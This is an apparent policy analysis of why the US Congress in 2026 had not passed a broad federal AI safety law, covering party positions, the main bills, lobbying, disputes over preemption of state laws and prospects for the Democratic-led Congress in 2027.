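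Basu is right that Trump's policy has favored fast AI development from the start, but overlooks his 2024 warning about AI on Fox Business. Trump seems to have changed his mind about the danger, or at least about what to say in public, while continuing to oppose binding federal rules.

Also on Monday, a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the House's six-week recess until it passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson refused. On Tuesday he said that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and he compared the warnings to other scares that came shortly before elections.

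Johnson's tone hardened over two days, and Trump's posts in between may have influenced him, but the change was small. On Sunday he had already preferred that companies act first, and his promise to hold a vote had depended on a solution that he said did not exist.

Other Republican leaders did not adopt Trump's language or push for a quick vote. Thune, by then the majority leader, said he was still working with Klobuchar on a bill but wasn't sure it would gain support. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that there had been no detailed discussion of AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch that Tuesday.

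Reports later that week gave opposite impressions of the party. On Thursday the conservative site RedState reported that Republican Senator John Kennedy's bill for an AI kill switch had stalled, and described "a happy consensus" among Republicans (Lower (2026), in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*). On Friday the liberal site Raw Story cited a report by the news channel MS NOW that more than a dozen Republicans took AI's risks seriously. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America," and Kennedy worried that AI could become something like an independent species.

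A dozen is about one in twenty of the Republicans in Congress, and MS NOW did not interview a random sample. Disagreeing with the word "hoax" also did not commit anyone to supporting a law. Thom Tillis insisted that the danger was real but wanted the industry to write the first standards. Fourteen months earlier, he had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. These positions are consistent, since a person can fear AI and still not trust legislators to regulate it.

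On September 23 three Republican senators questioned the companies' motives. Cruz told a reporter that the warnings looked like an attempt to lock in the largest firms' dominance, and Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products (Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026)). Budd opposed slowing down but wanted companies to focus their engineering on safety. Rick Scott of Florida thought businesses usually ask for regulation to keep out competitors.

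Some people on the left had similar suspicions. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that the labs' heavy spending might be the real reason they wanted a slowdown, and that the government could use existing laws. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon's prediction was wrong and said extreme forecasts usually damage the forecaster's credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn about AI.

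Trump, Johnson and the heads of the largest technology companies had lunch at the White House on September 29. Hours earlier, Johnson told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, *'I hope it's voluntary'*, 2026). After the lunch, Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment" that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely. The commitment allowed that these steps could become law "over time" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

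In the Senate that day, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating a federal AI safety board. Cruz blocked it, saying the bill gave the board too much power and left state laws in place. He also said he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. The same day, his fellow Republican Hawley called in The Washington Post for mandatory testing before release, which was the clearest Republican support for binding rules.

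### Did Republicans dissent because of the election?

Cramer's remark about an unpopular position suggests that some Republicans were worried about voters, as they had been for a while. In 2025 Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, predicted that a backlash against AI would help Democratic candidates (Raw Story's *GOP worried by 'growing pressure' of one hot-topic issue dominating Trump admin*). *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution* (Bobic, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 many Republican candidates were promising to pause new data centers, and that Trump's enthusiasm for the centers was undercutting that message.

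But fear of losing in November does not explain which senators spoke out. Tillis, Cramer, Kennedy and Hawley did, while Cruz, Scott and Budd dismissed the warnings, and none of the seven was on the ballot. Tillis was retiring, and the other six were not due to face voters until 2028 or later. Their own convictions and the people they listened to probably mattered more. Senators in the middle of a term may also have felt freer to contradict a president whose support they did not need that autumn.

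Voter pressure better explains what candidates said about data centers, where ignoring local anger was more obviously risky. It may also have indirectly influenced senators with safe seats, if they were trying to protect their party's majority.

### From October to December

Republicans kept arguing after the White House lunch. By early October, Hawley's campaign against the industry had exposed a wider division in the party, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

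Trump became more willing to talk about limits, at least with China. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November and said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement from the talks included this.

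The Republican defeat in the midterms cannot fully explain this, because the dialogue with China began before it. It is also unclear whether Trump has changed his mind about regulation. In his September posts he also boasted that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A voluntary review, shares in the companies, a commitment signed at the White House and an understanding with Xi would all leave the president in charge. He seems to object mostly to binding rules from Congress or the states. If so, talk of guardrails with China is weak evidence that he would sign a testing law.

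Democrats' positions shifted in different directions after the party won both chambers. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter laws, whereas her earlier bill with Obernolte would have overridden some of them. Casar introduced the pause bill with Sanders in September, but in November he described a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress (Reason, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged a pause in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek (2026).

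The prospect of power may explain both changes. It frees Trahan to ask for more, but it gives Casar a reason to ask for less, because he has a chance of passing something.

### Who changed their mind

No study seems to have tracked what members of Congress said about AI through the autumn of 2026. The table compares the earlier and later positions of seven politicians. These positions are easy to document, but the seven are not a representative sample.

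| Politician | 2023 or 2024 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump (R) | Called AI possibly the most dangerous thing out there; promised to cancel Biden's order | Called the warnings a hoax; opposed binding rules | Large on the danger, small on rules |
| Hawley (R) | Proposed licenses for advanced models | Proposed mandatory testing | Small |
| Thune (R) | Sponsored a bill with Klobuchar | Was drafting another with her | Small |
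| Cruz (R) | Opposed Biden's order | Blocked Warner's bill; was helping to draft one on catastrophic risks | Some, toward regulation |
| Johnson (R) | Set up a bipartisan task force | Said companies could regulate themselves | Some, away from regulation |
| Warner (D) | Proposed a voluntary database of AI security incidents, with Tillis | Proposed enforceable safety standards | Large, toward regulation |
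| Lieu (D) | Proposed a commission to study regulation | Proposed shutdown powers | Large, toward regulation |

The Republicans in Congress mostly kept their positions on AI regulation, while Democrats Warner and Lieu changed theirs. The two Democrats were probably responding to AI becoming far more capable and to companies reporting safety incidents. Rivalry with Trump may have encouraged them too, but it doesn't explain why Lieu chose a Republican cosponsor.

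Sponsorship also suggests where the parties still overlap. Thune and Klobuchar, Hawley and Blumenthal, Obernolte and Trahan, and Lieu and Moran are bipartisan pairs whose proposals cover accountability, testing, transparency and shutdown powers. Sanders and Casar had no prominent Republican partner for a pause. Warner's known cosponsor was a fellow Democrat, Brian Schatz, although Hawley asked for something similar on the day Cruz blocked the bill.

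### The comparison with TikTok

Trump changed his position on TikTok even more abruptly. In August 2020 he tried to ban the app by executive order, which Biden withdrew in 2021. By March 2024 Trump opposed a ban, while Biden promised to sign a bill to force TikTok's sale. Most House Republicans voted for the bill anyway, so Trump's new position had not become his party's.

That changed once he returned to office in January 2025 and had the power to act on it. He repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law while his administration arranged a sale. A few Republican senators, including Tom Cotton, objected to the delay, but Congress did nothing to stop it. Republicans who had voted for the law could tolerate the president's actions without renouncing their votes.

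Shortly before his reversal, Trump met Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm owned a large stake in TikTok's parent company. Trump said they had not discussed the app and that he opposed a ban because it would benefit Facebook. The timing alone does not establish whether Yass influenced him.

Republicans could easily follow the same pattern on AI, calling the danger real while leaving policy to Trump. The main difference is that fear of China was the strongest argument for restricting TikTok and united Republicans with Democrats, whereas Johnson and Cruz use that fear to argue against restricting AI. An agreement with Xi on guardrails would weaken their argument, but only if it limited what Chinese developers could do.

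## Why majority support has not produced a broad federal AI safety law

Most policy changes that a majority of Americans want do not happen within a few years, so the lack of a broad AI safety law is less unusual than it looks from the polls. Democrats will be able to remove some of the obstacles to such a law when they take over Congress in January 2027, but not all.

### How often majorities get their way

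Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a proposed change in national policy. The government made the change within four years about 30% of the time when a narrow majority favored it, and about 43% of the time when 80% did. The University of Maryland's survey found 81% support for testing decision-making AI in March 2024, so on that record a law by 2028 would be slightly less likely than not.

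In their better-known analysis, Gilens and Page compared the policy preferences of middle-income people, affluent people (those near the top tenth of incomes) and organized interest groups. In a model that included all three, moving from the lowest to the highest level of support among the affluent raised the chance of a policy change by 76 percentage points. The same shift raised it by 56 points for interest groups and only 3 points for middle-income people.

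Other political scientists doubt that the middle class has so little influence. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's model tends to understate it. The affluent and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes their effects hard to separate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed in only 185 of the 1,779 cases, and that the affluent got their way in 53% of those. Gilens and Page answer that people who win only because the rich agree with them have no influence of their own. This dispute matters less for AI than the finding on interest groups does, because polls give little reason to think that wealthy people oppose AI rules.

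States also often fail to do what most of their residents want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in every state on 39 policies, such as abortion rules and health coverage. States were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, but they followed the majority only about half the time. They followed it more often on issues that got more public attention.

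In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw used state data from 1936 to 2014 to study how policy responds to public opinion. When a state's public became more liberal, its policies later did too, largely because officials already in office adapted. But these changes took many years to add up. A hypothetical state that closed 5% of the remaining gap between policy and opinion each year would close about 40% of the original gap in ten years. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI rules for only a few years, and Congress faces obstacles that most state legislatures don't, such as the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

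### The main bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, covered job training, research and fraud as well as safety. In July they introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. The largest developers would have to keep a licensed outside verifier with constant access to their records. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, or up to 90 days with a final one.

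The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to Homeland Security. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the department could act after a loss of control, or after an AI system's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill does not cover models that anyone can download and run, which Lieu called "a difficult problem" in Representative Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill*.

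Both bills reached the House on July 23, and they conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to rewrite that clause to give Homeland Security its own power to restrict models. Representatives who support a power to shut down dangerous models therefore already disagree about which department should hold it.

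The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing a very powerful model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not require models to pass, so a developer that took part could release one that did badly unless Congress later acted on the department's recommendations. Voters who tell pollsters they want mandatory testing may well assume that testing would keep dangerous models off the market.

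John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had not released the text of their bill by mid-September. It is probably the draft described in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), because Ted Cruz, who was helping with the bill, also said it concerned catastrophic risks. The draft would legally require developers to design their products to prevent such risks, and would involve federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also override state AI laws.

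Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

In the table, a dash means that published accounts of the bill mention no effect on state laws.

| Bill | Main rule | Lead sponsors | Effect on state laws | Progress |
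|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, then FRONTIER Act | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports; suspension by the Commerce Secretary | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Blocks new duties for developers in three areas | Referred to two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working off switch; shutdown by Homeland Security | Moran (R), Lieu (D) | – | Introduced in the House |
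| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department testing before release | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No clause on them | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| Thune–Klobuchar draft | Probably a duty to prevent catastrophic risks | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Probably overrides them | Text unreleased in mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | – | Introduced |

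### What companies wanted

Anthropic, which has called for slower AI development, wrote its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterward. The delay in waiting for a court could matter a great deal if a model was spreading across the internet.

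The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state laws in proposals they sent to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supported the Great American AI Act but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime," Roll Call reported. The companies thus agreed more on overriding state laws than on which federal rules to accept in exchange.

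### Floor leaders and the September recess

In mid-September 2026, while AI dominated the news, the House left Washington early and did not plan to return until after the midterms, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Mike Johnson refused to delay the recess. He promised to call members back if the House had a solution, but this meant little because he had sent home the committees where members usually work out solutions.

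Representatives can sometimes bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee if 218 members sign. But the bill must first have spent 30 legislative days in committee, and the House must be in session to vote on it, so the recess also prevented members from using this procedure.

The recess clearly shows that one person can keep an issue off the floor without a recorded vote, but it is weaker evidence that he prevented a law. No AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee in July. The Senate stayed for another two weeks and passed no safety law either. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. Members returned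 in November but had not passed a broad law by early December.

### The president

Trump's opposition gives Republican leaders a good reason not to schedule a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. A vote on a bill with such requirements would force Republicans to choose between the president and a popular rule.

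But Congress also failed to pass a broad law in 2023 and 2024, when President Joe Biden wanted AI safeguards and Democrats controlled the Senate. Thune and Klobuchar's earlier bill got through committee in that Congress but went no further. The Republican House might have blocked it anyway, and public concern was less urgent than in 2026. Even so, a supportive president would probably not have been enough.

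### Committees, lobbyists and staff

Rivalry among committee members has slowed bills in the Senate. Hawley's testing bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, favors much lighter rules. His own bill would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). Marsha Blackburn, another Republican on the committee, wrote a competing draft of nearly 300 pages that included a duty of care for developers (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). Cruz needed Democrats for a bipartisan markup, but the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was not part of the negotiations in September.

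Party leaders can get rival committees to merge their bills, but in 2026 they did not. Committee rivalry therefore explains the delay better than it explains the lack of a law.

Lobbying probably explains more. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Max Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies employ about 360 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) argues that both parties have long given way to the industry's money and its warnings about the economy.

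AI companies have so far avoided binding federal safety rules, but they have repeatedly failed to get Congress to override state laws, which many of them badly wanted. Lobbying against a bill is easier than lobbying for one, because a single committee chairman or 41 senators can block it. These procedures have helped stop both new federal rules and attempts to override state laws.

The changes to the Obernolte–Trahan proposal are similarly mixed. The June version required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to keep an outside verifier. The July version required this only of companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which addresses part of NetChoice's complaint. But Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Peters,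 a Democratic sponsor, thanking researchers and civil society groups for improving the bill. The bill's emergency powers also do not favor the industry.

Moran puts more weight on Congress's lack of technical staff. The Office of Technology Assessment gave members independent advice on subjects from acid rain to polygraphs from 1974 until 1995, when Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed it. Members now depend more on the industry for information, which may well make them easier to frighten or reassure, but they have still written detailed bills. California, New York and Illinois also passed laws on frontier AI without the resources of Congress, so a shortage of experts cannot be the main obstacle.

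### Agreement that disappears in the details

Suppose 70 senators want to require AI testing and 30 oppose it. Of the 70, 34 want one national standard and will vote only for a bill that overrides state laws, while 36 will vote only for a bill that leaves state laws alone. Neither version gets close to 60 votes, although all 70 senators can truthfully tell their constituents that they support testing.

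Preemption of state AI laws has divided potential supporters of a federal bill, although some members would accept a bill with or without it. Trump administration officials wanted preemption in the Great American AI Act, while the Texas Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption. He supported the Kill Switch Act a few weeks later.

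Polls miss disagreements over the details of a bill because they usually ask about one rule at a time and leave out which department would enforce it, what would happen to state laws and whether a model has to pass the required tests. A senator who votes against a testing bill can say, often sincerely, that it was the wrong bill, which makes it hard for voters to punish the senator.

This disagreement and leaders' control of the floor seem to be the most important obstacles, and they reinforce each other. Leaders have little reason to schedule a bill that lacks the votes, and without a scheduled vote, members have little reason to give up their preferred version.

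### A bill that did pass

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it after a Texas teenager, Elliston Berry, and her mother told Cruz's office that a classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Constituent contact was highly effective in this case, but it put the issue on a senator's agenda rather than changing his vote.

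The Take It Down Act faced almost none of the obstacles to a broad safety law. Ted Cruz chaired the Senate committee that handled it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the president promised to sign it. Companies such as Meta and Snap supported it, and it did not try to replace the laws that most states already had on nonconsensual intimate images. The harm was also familiar and had identifiable victims, so Congress did not have to decide how dangerous a future model might be. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use the requirement to remove reported images within 48 hours to get lawful material taken down, but they persuaded almost nobody in Congress.

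Even this bill took two attempts to pass. The Senate passed it without objection in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it.

One success is not enough to determine which of these advantages mattered most. It does show that Congress can pass some AI regulation, and it suggests that rules on particular harms are much more likely to pass than rules on how companies develop their models.

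### Plans for the new Congress

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has promised to "rein in Big Tech." He can already choose from Trahan's November outline, Lieu's shutdown bill and Casar's narrower ban. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House proposal that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. In the Senate, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks on the day that proposal came out.

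Democrats do not yet agree on how hard to push. Peters complained to Politico that the discussion of AI so far had been "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact."

A special committee on AI could help lawmakers settle on one plan. The Center for American Progress (2026) proposes one with members from both chambers, mainly to deal with AI that automates AI research. The House could create its own by majority vote, without approval from the Senate or the president. But select committees often lack the power to send bills to the floor, in which case Pallone's committee would still have to approve any bill. The special committee was still a proposal in early December. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, announced a new task force on December 3, but it was on corruption (*SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE*, 2026).

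Democrats can also investigate without Trump's approval. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that members have promised into AI companies, data centers and the chipmaker Nvidia. Committees could subpoena documents about safety incidents that no current federal law requires companies to publish.

### What could get past a veto

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. He expected that within months Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

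On those numbers, Democrats would need only four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Finding four is realistic, since Hawley already supports mandatory testing, John Kennedy has sponsored a kill switch bill, and Kevin Cramer has criticized Trump's stance. Getting past Trump is much harder because he can still veto any federal AI law, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member voted, an override would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

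Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because Trump hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. That is possible, but on September 29 Trump and company executives chose a voluntary commitment, and he has not clearly committed to binding rules since.

A defense bill would give Democrats more leverage. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies, and Congress overrode him with many Republican votes. Jeffries is already trying this approach on a different AI issue. In November he asked for "ironclad" controls on chip exports in the current defense bill (Parks, 2026, *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*). Republicans might override a veto to save military pay and weapons programs, but they could also refuse to include an AI rule in the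 bill.

Otherwise, Democrats will probably have to offer Trump something he wants, most obviously a limit on state AI laws. Trahan's November outline would give him very little, since it leaves stricter state laws in force. He seems more likely to sign a law that requires testing and incident reports, in return for a narrow override of state rules on the same subjects, than one that lets the government refuse to approve a model.
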